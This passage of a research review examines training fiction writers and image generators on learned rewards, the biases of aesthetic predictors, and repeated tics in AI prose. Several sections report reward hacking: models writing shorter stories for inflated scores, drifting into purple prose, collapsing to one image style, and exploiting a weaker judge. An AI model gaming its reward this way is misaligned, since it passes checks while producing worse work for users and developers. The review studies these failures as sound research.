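Training makes stories with a positive push more probable and those with a negative push less probable. This judge compares pairs of stories instead of scoring them, so the researchers picked one story at random from each group, then gave +1 to every story that beat it and −1 to every story that lost to it. The writing model had 72 billion parameters and had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of fiction and related text. It received a background, character profiles and an outline, so, like the imitators in Chakrabarty's blind test, it didn't have to invent the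 plot.

Li and colleagues also trained a writer with the ordinary reward model in place of their judge, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human evaluators preferred stories from the writer trained with the judge 62.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's explicit reasoning. But the ordinary reward model was barely better than guessing, so the experiment may show only that a more accurate judge trains a better writer.

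### A rubric, and a human story in every group

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, did without a specially trained judge. At every training step, Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, marked each new story against a rubric and pointed to evidence in the text. Six dimensions add up to 100 points: following the prompt, plot and pacing, depth of character, voice, vividness of scenes, and thematic and emotional richness. Ten others subtract up to 151 points, for faults such as incoherence, generic phrases, explaining too much, weak dialogue, predictability and overwrought language. The judge can also give a bonus or a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the rubric doesn't cover:

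score = positive points − negative points + bonus − penalty.

Scores run from −159 to 108, and the researchers divide them by 108 before training. A separate calculation takes points off for repetition, the wrong length and nearly empty answers.

The story-writing model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. The training data came from 100 short-story anthologies the researchers bought, with stories by 431 authors and none longer than 4,000 words. Because anthologies don't come with writing prompts, the researchers worked backwards from each story to a prompt, which gave 1,388 prompt–story pairs. Training cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge.

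Rajendhran and colleagues worried that the model's stories would end up with such similar scores that comparing them would teach it little, so they added a human story from an anthology to every group. For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and the judge scores them along with the human one. The group average and standard deviation are calculated from the model's five stories only. The human story's influence on training is multiplied by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps.

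Suppose the model's five stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the human story scores 0.70, which is 3 standard deviations above that average. The human story's push is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, slightly more than the push of 1 for a model story that scores 0.50. The model learns from the human story as it would in imitation, but the judge's score sets how strongly. If the judge scored the human story below the model's average, training would push the model away from it.

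### The real next chapter as the reward

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) introduces a reward that doesn't require a judge. The paper uses 30 novels published in or after 2024, too recent to be in its models' training data. At each point in a book, the model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons and then writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. To compute the reward, a frozen copy of the original model measures how predictable the author's real chapter is with and without the plan.

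The measure is perplexity, which rises with the average surprise per token, so a lower value means a more predictable text. The reward depends on

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100.

If the plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter from 20 to 19.6, that 2% improvement earns the full reward of 1. An improvement between 1% and 2% earns 0.9, one between 0.05% and 1% earns 0.5, and anything smaller earns 0. The thresholds are low because plans rarely help much. Before training, the plans made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict on average.

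This comes closer to a checker than anything else tried for fiction, since a program computes the reward from a fixed text. The reward measures whether a plan makes the chapter the author wrote more likely. If a novelist wrote the chapter in which the engineer switches off the exchange, a plan in which he refuses to do so would get a low reward, even if it would make a better book. Gurung and Lapata assume that plans which make real chapters more likely also lead to better chapters. In 60 human comparisons, they found a correlation of 0.33 between the improvement in likelihood and readers' choices, which supports the assumption only weakly. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses its own variant of the reward, called Contrastive Improvement, on the same task.

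Plain imitation did badly in both this study and POLARIS. Gurung and Lapata trained a model directly on the novels' chapters, and it repeated itself so much that they had to cut the repetitions before showing its chapters to readers. When Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate their anthology stories, its average score under the rubric fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and on prompts for 1,000 to 2,000 words it wrote about four times the requested length. Imitation did work well when GPT-4o was trained on one author's books, but that model was probably much larger, and it wrote passages of a few hundred words, so it had less text in which to lose coherence.

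### Purple prose and short stories

Early in the work on POLARIS, models trained towards the rubric's positive dimensions began to write purple prose. A judge scoring stories for a distinctive voice and vivid scenes can find more evidence of both in a story with an image in every sentence, and the positive dimensions don't penalize additional images. The researchers then added a dimension that subtracts points for overwrought language.

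Even with the patch, Rajendhran and colleagues found that overwrought prose responded less clearly to training than most other faults, and they suggest that the habit may come from the original model. Two human evaluators later read some of the stories and often found the language heavy or full of jargon. In one story, a reformed hacker on a first date narrates the evening as a network connection ("Zero packet loss"). An automated judge gave it 18 out of 20 for voice and 15 for coherence. One evaluator liked the idea but thought the story had too much jargon and was incoherent throughout, and the other reported learning almost nothing about the date.

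Models could also earn inflated scores by writing less. A story of 350 words has fewer sentences in which a judge can find a cliché or a contradiction, so it loses fewer points than a longer story of the same quality. A heavy penalty for the wrong length often made training unstable, so the researchers multiplied the total reward by

√(words written / words requested),

with a minimum of 0.15. If a request asks for 1,400 words and the model writes 350, its reward is halved. As published, the formula has a gap, because halving a negative total makes it less negative. A bad short story therefore gets some relief, although the separate penalty for length works against this.

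When asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the trained model still wrote 28% less than requested, compared with 12% less for the original model. The training may still have given it an incentive to write short, or it may have written less because it never trained on stories longer than 4,000 words. The original model's longer stories were much less coherent.

Using human stories as anchors risks memorisation. Given a story's first 50 to 200 tokens and the notes that had accompanied it in training, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens word for word in 6% to 7% of tests. Given only the writing prompt, it never did so in 500 tests.

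### Training against a weaker judge

In these studies, a rising reward could mean that the stories were improving or that the model was getting better at exploiting the judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tried to tell the two apart by training against one judge and measuring the results with another. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench and froze it. It matched the Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to copy its verdicts. Some of these gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

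The researchers used each small judge to train a story writer through repeated rounds of DPO. In every round, the writer produced two new stories per prompt and the small judge picked the better one. Every ten training steps, the researchers saved some of the writer's stories and had both the small judge and the reference compare them with stories from other points in training. They converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss.

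In one run, the writer and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. The reference ratings imply that a story from step 320 would beat one from step 460 about 85% of the time. This looks like over-optimization, although the ratings are noisy, and the reference rating was 577 only ten steps before the end.

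At every size, the judges that reasoned matched the reference more often than the judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained writers with higher peak ratings from the reference, and in five of the eight the gap was statistically clear. One reasoning judge trained a better writer when the researchers stopped the judge's training at 79.2% agreement with the reference than when they continued to 82.3%. So a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better writer, which complicates the explanation for the results in *Rewarding Creativity*. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse at training writers, because the two groups of judges also learned by different methods.

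Larger judges did help. When the judges gave only a verdict, a writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 with a judge of its own size and at 1,719 with one of 14 billion. DPO has its own version of the brake λ, and the weakest setting tested led to the highest ratings from both the reference and the writer's own judge. This is surprising because raising λ is a standard defence against over-optimization, but these runs may simply have been too short for a weak brake to do harm.

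Raychev and colleagues caution that the reference's ratings don't measure quality as people judge it. The reference was trained on votes on human-written stories, and matching those votes doesn't show that it can judge what a model writes after hundreds of training steps. A falling rating could mean that the stories got worse, or that the reference could no longer judge them accurately. The researchers also suspect that a trained judge may revert to its original model's preferences on unfamiliar text. All the judges started from the same family of models, and the reference gave only verdicts, so shared preferences could partly explain why it gave higher ratings to writers trained by verdict-only judges.

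One result is a clear sign that the reference missed something important. When the writer trained by a verdict-only judge of its own size reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time can't penalise repetition across the whole set.

### Who measured the gains

The table sorts the main results by who did the measuring. The figures for Raychev's study come from the run with the reasoning judge.

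| Study | The signal used in training | Another model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reward rose steadily | – | Won 72.4% and lost 17.5% against the imitation-only model; won 59.1% and lost 25.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Third of 14 models in head-to-head comparisons | Average rubric score rose from 18.5 to 52.1 | Won 67.5% against the original model and 51.2% against one three times its size, counting ties as half |
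| Gurung and Lapata | Plans made real chapters 0.6% to 1.7% more predictable, depending on genre | – | Preferred 76.5% of the time to the original model, and 64.7% to the original model with untrained plans |
| Raychev and colleagues | Rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 | Rating fell from 803 to 501 | – |

Gains measured by the training signal are the weakest evidence, since a model can make them by exploiting the signal. POLARIS's third place is evidence of this kind because Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied its training reward, also judged the head-to-head comparisons. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that the judge wasn't favouring itself, because it ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS, but POLARIS had been trained to write what that judge rewards. The comparisons used a different rubric from the one in training, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

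A second model judge protects against the quirks of the first, but not against tastes that the two share. GPT-5.4 gave POLARIS the 52.1 in the table, and its scores barely changed when it marked the same stories three times. It also scored its own stories at 72.4 and the human stories from the anthologies at 68.7, so either it can write better short fiction than most published authors or its taste differs from that of the editors who chose the stories. The evidence that the human anchor helped is mixed. GPT-5.4 scored the same training without human stories in the groups at 49.7, but the researchers ran each version only once, so the 2.4-point difference could be chance. The gap was wider, 44.1 against 37.7, for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the anchored version clearly higher throughout training, but it supplied the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part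 in the training, scored the two versions almost equally on two broader tests of writing.

Human evaluations, usually small, confirmed some of the gains. For POLARIS, two people rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.36 for the overall score. The range of uncertainty for the win rate over the original model is 55% to 80%, so the improvement is probably real. Some of the texts weren't fiction, though, and one prompt was for the background to a research project on supermarket software.

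POLARIS's lead over the larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, depended on how the stories were evaluated. GPT-5.4, using the training rubric, scored POLARIS nine points higher on new prompts taken from anthologies. Human evaluators, who read answers to prompts from two other tests, found no difference. On one of those tests, GPT-5.4 also scored the two models almost equally, using a different rubric. POLARIS may therefore have learned to write stories suited to its rubric and anthologies without becoming a better writer in general than the larger model.

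Li and colleagues report the largest human study, with 300 prompts, and the clearest wins. But they don't say who the evaluators were, how many took part or how well they agreed. If the evaluators were screenwriters like those who labelled the training data, the result would show that the model learned that profession's taste. The model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general assistant from 2025, but it was specialised for this kind of task.

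Gurung and Lapata recruited people who worked in creative writing and collected 20 judgments for each comparison. Their percentages match 13 and 11 wins out of 17, presumably after leaving out ties. If evaluators chose at random, the trained model would still win at least 11 of 17 about one time in six, so the evidence that training improved the plans is weak. Readers also saw less benefit in plot and character than in creativity and language, which is odd for a method that trains planning.

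None of these human studies reports a full comparison between a trained model's stories and published ones. Gurung and Lapata included the real chapters in an early test but dropped them because readers almost always chose them.

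## Training image generators on aesthetic scores

The training runs on fiction date from 2025 and 2026. By then, researchers had been training image generators on learned aesthetic scores for several years, using far more ratings than the fiction runs had. Failures are also easier to see in images, because anyone can tell at a glance that a picture is too dark or too glossy.

### From a picture to a number

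An aesthetic predictor scores a picture in two steps. A large image model first turns the picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that describes it. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. A small model then turns the vector into a rating. In the simplest case,

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b,

where the v's are the numbers in the vector. The training program picks the weights w and the constant b that bring the scores closest to ratings people gave. CLIP itself doesn't change, so the ratings only have to settle the weights, and a few thousand can be enough to start with.

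The best-known predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, its founder Schuhmann (2022) describes a first version trained on 5,000 ratings. For the second, he combined three collections of ratings from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces where these ratings came from.

| Collection | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Who rated them |
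|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography competition site |
| SAC | 146,372 AI images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The collections measure different things. The AI enthusiasts rated each picture on its own, while the photographers voted on pictures entered in contests with set themes, such as skyscapes. Some larger networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann chose a simple linear model because he preferred how it ranked LAION's pictures.

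LAION first used the predictor as a filter. Of 2.37 billion web images with English captions, 600 million scored 5 or higher, and Stable Diffusion V1, an open image generator, was trained on those. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher, about one in 3,800. The predictor's first version had given much higher scores, with 120 million images above 7 and 8 million above 8. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which version gave it.

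Filtering by aesthetic score can only select pictures that already exist. If the score is used as a reward, the generator can make pictures that score higher than any in the predictor's training data, and nobody has checked whether the score still matches what people like in that range.

### Predictors trained on choices

The LAION predictor receives the picture but not the request, so an attractive picture of a sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a wiring diagram. Later predictors take the request into account and are trained on choices between two pictures made for the same request.

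*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes the training data for two of these predictors. For HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, researchers generated pictures with many different models and had annotators choose between them. For PickScore, people generated pictures in a web app and chose between the results, so the person choosing was usually the one who had wanted the picture. Both predictors are versions of CLIP, fine-tuned so that the chosen picture tends to score higher.

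The next version, HPSv3, had stricter rules. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv3's annotators had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time to take part, and that 89% of them were between 18 and 40. The developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filter makes the data cleaner and raises any match rate on similar pairs, but as with LitBench's stories, it drops the close calls where people's tastes differ.

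The largest collection described in this literature comes from Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the outputs of two models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses about 5 million Arena votes on pictures by more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. The researchers removed careless voters and poor requests, then fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures to make the score depend less on these surface properties.

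### How the score enters training

Most image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. In diffusion models, each step includes a little fresh randomness, so a program can calculate how probable the step was, as it can for each token in a story. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train on any score at all. Their method, DDPO, generates a batch of pictures, scores the finished ones, and makes the steps behind high-scoring pictures more probable:

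update = score × sum over the steps of the gradient of log p(step).

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic score, using prompts that named 45 common animals. The model went from making naturalistic pictures to making artistic drawings, possibly because the LAION predictor's highest-rated training pictures were mostly artwork. When they rewarded small files instead of beauty, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, and when they rewarded large files, it added noise and sharp edges. The effects of training also carried over to animals and objects that weren't in the training prompts.

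A predictor is a neural network, so a program can also calculate how changing each pixel would change the score and use this to adjust the generator without trial and error. This is harder with text because a word can't change by a small amount.

Diffusion-DPO trains directly on people's choices instead of using a predictor, as DPO does for language models. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) compares it with a newer variant, with both trained on the Pick-a-Pic dataset, and reports that the newer one did better on HPSv2 and PickScore. But PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its scores partly measure how closely each model fit that dataset.

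Many newer generators are flow models, which turn noise into a picture by following a learned direction at each step. Only the starting noise is random, so the training program has no alternative steps to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at every step and corrects the direction to compensate, which in theory leaves the overall spread of pictures unchanged. This allows training with GRPO, the method used for several of the story-writing models. Generating training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to make training more efficient still by also learning from pictures that earlier versions of the model made, with a correction for how the probabilities have changed since.

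### One style, and scores that miss it

Liu and colleagues trained the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on three rewards. For two of them, a program checked the picture, either by counting and locating objects or by reading the text in it. On the object task, the share of correct pictures rose from 63% to 95%. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the share was still 95% and quality barely changed. So training on a reliable checker can still make pictures worse in ways the checker doesn't measure.

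The third reward was PickScore. Without the penalty, quality measures stayed high, but the generator's pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The researchers had chosen four automatic measures to catch this kind of exploitation, but none did. The LAION score was even higher for the collapsed model (6.15) than for the one trained with the penalty (5.92). All four scored one picture at a time, so they couldn't detect that the pictures were alike. Raychev's judge had the same weakness with stories. The penalty prevented the collapse and lowered PickScore only from 23.41 to 23.31.

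In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on the learned score HPSv2, and its pictures became oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward, another learned score, made the pictures steadily darker as the reward rose. Training on HPSv2 also made the model worse at following requests. Its score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on a test of 600 requests, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked specific points in each picture. Adding CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its request raised the score to 61.8, but some of the oversaturation remained.

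*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that combining rewards only partly helps. Across several reward models, training often produced pictures with visible artifacts that still scored highly. The paper proposes adding a small reward model trained on selected examples to penalise artifacts. Fine detail can also suffer because general reward models weren't built to notice it. *BeautyGRPO* (2026), a paper on retouching portraits, argues that these models judge the picture as a whole and miss the balance between smooth skin and natural texture, so it uses a separate reward model trained on retouched faces.

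### Tiny gaps and pairwise rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the step in GRPO that divides each picture's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. If four similar pictures score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13, GRPO weights them −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 in training, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which may be an error in the reward model, therefore changes the generator as much as a real difference in quality.

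Instead, they compare the pictures in pairs and use each one's win rate as its reward. Trained this way, FLUX.1-dev scored 69.5 on the 600 requests, against 63.6 with UnifiedReward, and it avoided the oversaturated and dark styles. It also scored highest on four automatic measures of image quality.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. If a judge ranks the same four pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again. Win rates therefore don't remove the magnification, and when the pictures are equally good, they may magnify a meaningless ranking just as much. The improvement more likely came from the judge. The pairwise runs used a version of UnifiedReward that reasons about two pictures side by side, while the other runs used models that score pictures separately.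 Researchers could test this by converting the separate scores into win rates and training on those.

Developers in 2026 combine several scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses the Arena model and PickScore, a check that everything requested is there, another that nothing unwanted has appeared, and a penalty for known ways of exploiting the reward. The preference score covers general appeal and doesn't explicitly check whether the image matches the request. The penalty resembles the one for overwrought language in POLARIS, and both can catch only habits that somebody has already noticed.

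### Whose taste the predictors carry

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, mostly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. Nothing from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white Western tastes.

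In the museum's own figures, the kind of object seems to matter more than the culture it comes from. The median score was 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, 4.29. The predictor was trained mostly on photographs entered in competitions, where a catalogue photograph of a vase would do badly. Taylor and colleagues also mention this explanation. A generator trained on the score would still learn to avoid images that look like catalogue photographs, including most of the museum's images of African art.

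Their second test, on 81,444 mostly Western works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, gives better evidence of taste because it compares paintings with paintings. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. But an audit may not predict what training will produce, because it ranks existing pictures while training searches for new ones that score higher. In DDPO, training with the same organization's predictor led a model from naturalistic pictures to drawings, which seems hard to reconcile with the WikiArt results.

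In the AVA rating data, voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, and contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores. The predictor learned only from average scores, so it could not distinguish a photograph that split the voters from one that everybody found mediocre. A pooled reward model also loses information about how much readers disagree on a story.

Other audits examine how the scores treat people in the pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) made 16,000 variants of face photographs by editing one attribute at a time, then scored them with seven models without a prompt. Models trained on people's choices favoured attractive faces, as individual raters had. ImageReward, whose rater instructions put the least weight on personal preference, was less affected. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that training image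 generators on such scores changed the race and gender of people in pictures when the prompt specified neither, and sexualised some groups more than others.

### When the user asks for an ugly picture

A user may want an image with blur, clashing colours or a face full of rage. Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models favour such images when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Ten generators then made pictures from both the original and rewritten captions. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption and had to score the better match higher. A large vision-language model judged which picture matched better, and its ratings agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

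| Scoring model | Trained on people's choices | Right picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP only measure how well a picture matches a text. Several of the other models started from them, so they had a basic ability to understand the requests, which training on preferences seems to have weakened. Most of the published figures imply that the harsh picture was the right answer nearly every time, so a model that simply scored ugly pictures higher would also have done well. This doesn't explain HPSv3's poor result, because it scored the polished picture higher most of the time even though the request described the harsh one.

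HPSv3 did the same with emotions. Given a happy face, an edited angry version and a request for anger, it scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. It also gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and about 10,000 real paintings an average of 5.86, which would place the paintings tenth on a leaderboard of 12 sources, mostly image generators.

The effect on generators was less uniform. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, produced a picture that fitted the harsh request better than its ordinary picture only about 36% of the time. It could draw happy faces but mostly failed at angry, frightened or sad ones. But the version of Stable Diffusion that Liu and colleagues trained with the penalty on PickScore followed harsh requests about as often as the original model. Flux Krea, trained towards its developers' own taste instead of a general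 average, did best of the FLUX models. The choice of score and strength of training therefore seem to matter more than whether a developer trains on taste at all.

Developers can defend polished images by arguing that most users prefer them. These images score higher because people comparing two pictures kept picking the polished one, and Guo and colleagues accept that a mainstream preference exists. When someone asks for a dog in a park without specifying a style, the majority's choice is a sensible guess. Developers can also argue that qualities such as blur are technical flaws. Guo and colleagues reply that artists use them deliberately, and that most of the qualities they tested, such as emotion and brightness, aren't flaws at all.

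The defence fails when the request is explicit, because the majority's choice between two pictures of dogs doesn't show what someone who asked for a blurred dog wants. A model can serve that person without serving the majority any worse. Google's Nano Banana made conventionally attractive pictures for ordinary requests, and its HPSv3 score fell the most, by 9.4 points, when the requests turned harsh. DanceFlux's score fell by 1.1. Guo and colleagues also fear that users will adapt their own taste to what the models offer, but their experiments tested only models.

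### What carries over to prose

The arithmetic is the same for stories, so GRPO magnifies small score gaps between them as it does between pictures. General appeal probably conflicts with some users' requests here too. If a user asks for a cold, unresolved version of the phone-call story, readers may well score it lower on average than a warm one. Researchers could adapt Guo's test to stories with little change by requesting flat, ugly or withholding prose and checking whether a reward model scores it higher or lower than a more conventional version.

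A program can check more things about a picture than about a story. For example, it can count the giraffes in an image or read the text on a sign, and rewards based on such checks produced some of the largest gains in Liu's study. The equivalents in fiction are word counts and required events, which leave out most of what makes a story good.

The biggest difference between judging pictures and judging stories is the time it takes. If a voter needs five seconds to choose between two pictures, Arena's 5 million votes took about 7,000 hours. If a reader needs eight minutes to read two short stories, the same number of choices would take about 670,000 hours. LitBench, by comparison, has fewer than 44,000 training pairs.

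A quick look is also a fairer test of a picture than of a story. People see many pictures for only a second or two, so a vote made at that speed resembles normal use, at least for an advertisement or an illustration. A preference for gloss may fade after months with the same picture on a wall, but Arena's votes don't measure that. Readers have to finish a story before they can form even a first response to it. A reader who chooses after one paragraph is judging the style of the sentences and can't take the ending into account.

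## Clichés, tics and sameness in the output of released models

Repetition takes longer to notice in prose than in pictures, where a few dozen samples from Liu's collapsed image generator were enough to show it. Researchers therefore collect many texts from released models and compare how often particular words, sentence patterns, literary images and plots appear in them and in human writing. A tic is a pattern that a model uses far more often than human writers do, though it may do no harm in any one text.

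### Grammar and favourite words

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (PNAS, 2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500-word openings written by people, had the models write the next 500 words, and measured 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the post-trained models used present participial clauses ("he put down the phone, *listening to the silence*") two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "realization"). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people.

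Later models still overuse participial clauses and nominalizations. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with people across conversation, fiction, academic writing and other kinds of text. All the models overused both in every kind of text, except for Alibaba's Qwen models when they wrote stories for prompts from r/WritingPrompts.

Model texts can have a more varied vocabulary than human texts individually but a narrower one as a collection. For example, a model can avoid repeating a word within a story and still use "palpable" in every story. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, one group of model texts scored 191 on a standard measure of vocabulary variety within single texts, compared with 97 for the human texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that, across whole collections, people use a wider range of both words and phrases than models.

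### "This is not a course"

Many readers regard it as the signature of AI prose to deny something and then replace it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric called this kind of self-correction epanorthosis. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted three forms of it ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. The prompts to Claude never mentioned the pattern. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

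| Kind of text | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

In speeches, Claude used the figure about twice as often as people did, and in informal answers it used it far less often. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models. Only these two gaps looked unlikely to be chance, and Boggia concedes that neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven kinds of text. The human speeches are also old, by speakers such as Lincoln and Jefferson, and the human fiction is by Arthur Conan Doyle.

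Errors by the counting program may matter more. Boggia checked an Italian version of the program against passages that two people had marked by hand. In model text, 82% of the cases it flagged were real corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people use "not" and "but" in so many ordinary contrasts. If the English version makes similar errors, the true rates in fiction would be about 1.3 for people and 3.4 for Claude, which reverses the order in the table. This estimate is rough because the program also missed about half the real cases. In Italian, Claude's rates were 57 in argument and 40 in speeches, compared with roughly 12 and 14 for people. The evidence that Claude overuses these corrections is fairly good for persuasive writing and uncertain elsewhere.

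### Sentences that are hard to take in

Readers also complain that recent AI prose is tiring. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, including verbs made from nouns ("calendar it"), stacks of three or more nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). They also counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human text. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

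All nine models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. In conversation, most also strung more nouns together and more often left out an optional "that". The human texts are a loose match, though, because Clark and colleagues compared the models' chats with film subtitles. In a second test, they machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with nearly the same content. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, so the models could have written more plainly. Machine translation tends to flatten human prose too, but the output of the small Llama models changed much less, so flattening probably isn't the whole explanation.

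The newest evidence suggests these habits can fade between releases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight. Clark and colleagues didn't test readers, so they showed that the models use constructions known to slow people down, but not how much harder these texts are to read.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that OLMo-2's stories became more predictable with post-training, while Clark and colleagues found that rare word combinations increased in the newer Olmo family, from the pretrained model to the assistant and again to the reasoning version. Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different things. Nik Khah and Bahreini averaged surprise over whole stories, using a model that predicts each word from all the preceding text. A text can be easy for such a model to predict and still contain word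 pairs that people rarely write. A model's tics would be both predictable and rare in human writing if the model used them often enough.

### Images and plots that come back

Bloggers have written some of the sharpest descriptions of repeated imagery. Astral Codex Ten discusses "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist about fiction by R1, a model DeepSeek released in early 2025. Nostalgebraist borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader at once. In one example, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, also listed devices that recur in several models' fiction, including a few dozen stock images, such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats, and phrases that join an abstract thing to a physical one.

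Astral Codex Ten finds little wrong with some of these phrases on their own but objects to meeting one every three sentences. Hume made the same complaint about florid writing. These impressions come from a few attentive readers who looked for the worst habits of particular models, so they don't show how common the habits are.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in plots. They gave GPT-4 the first part of "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 endings, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Each ending would seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the others.

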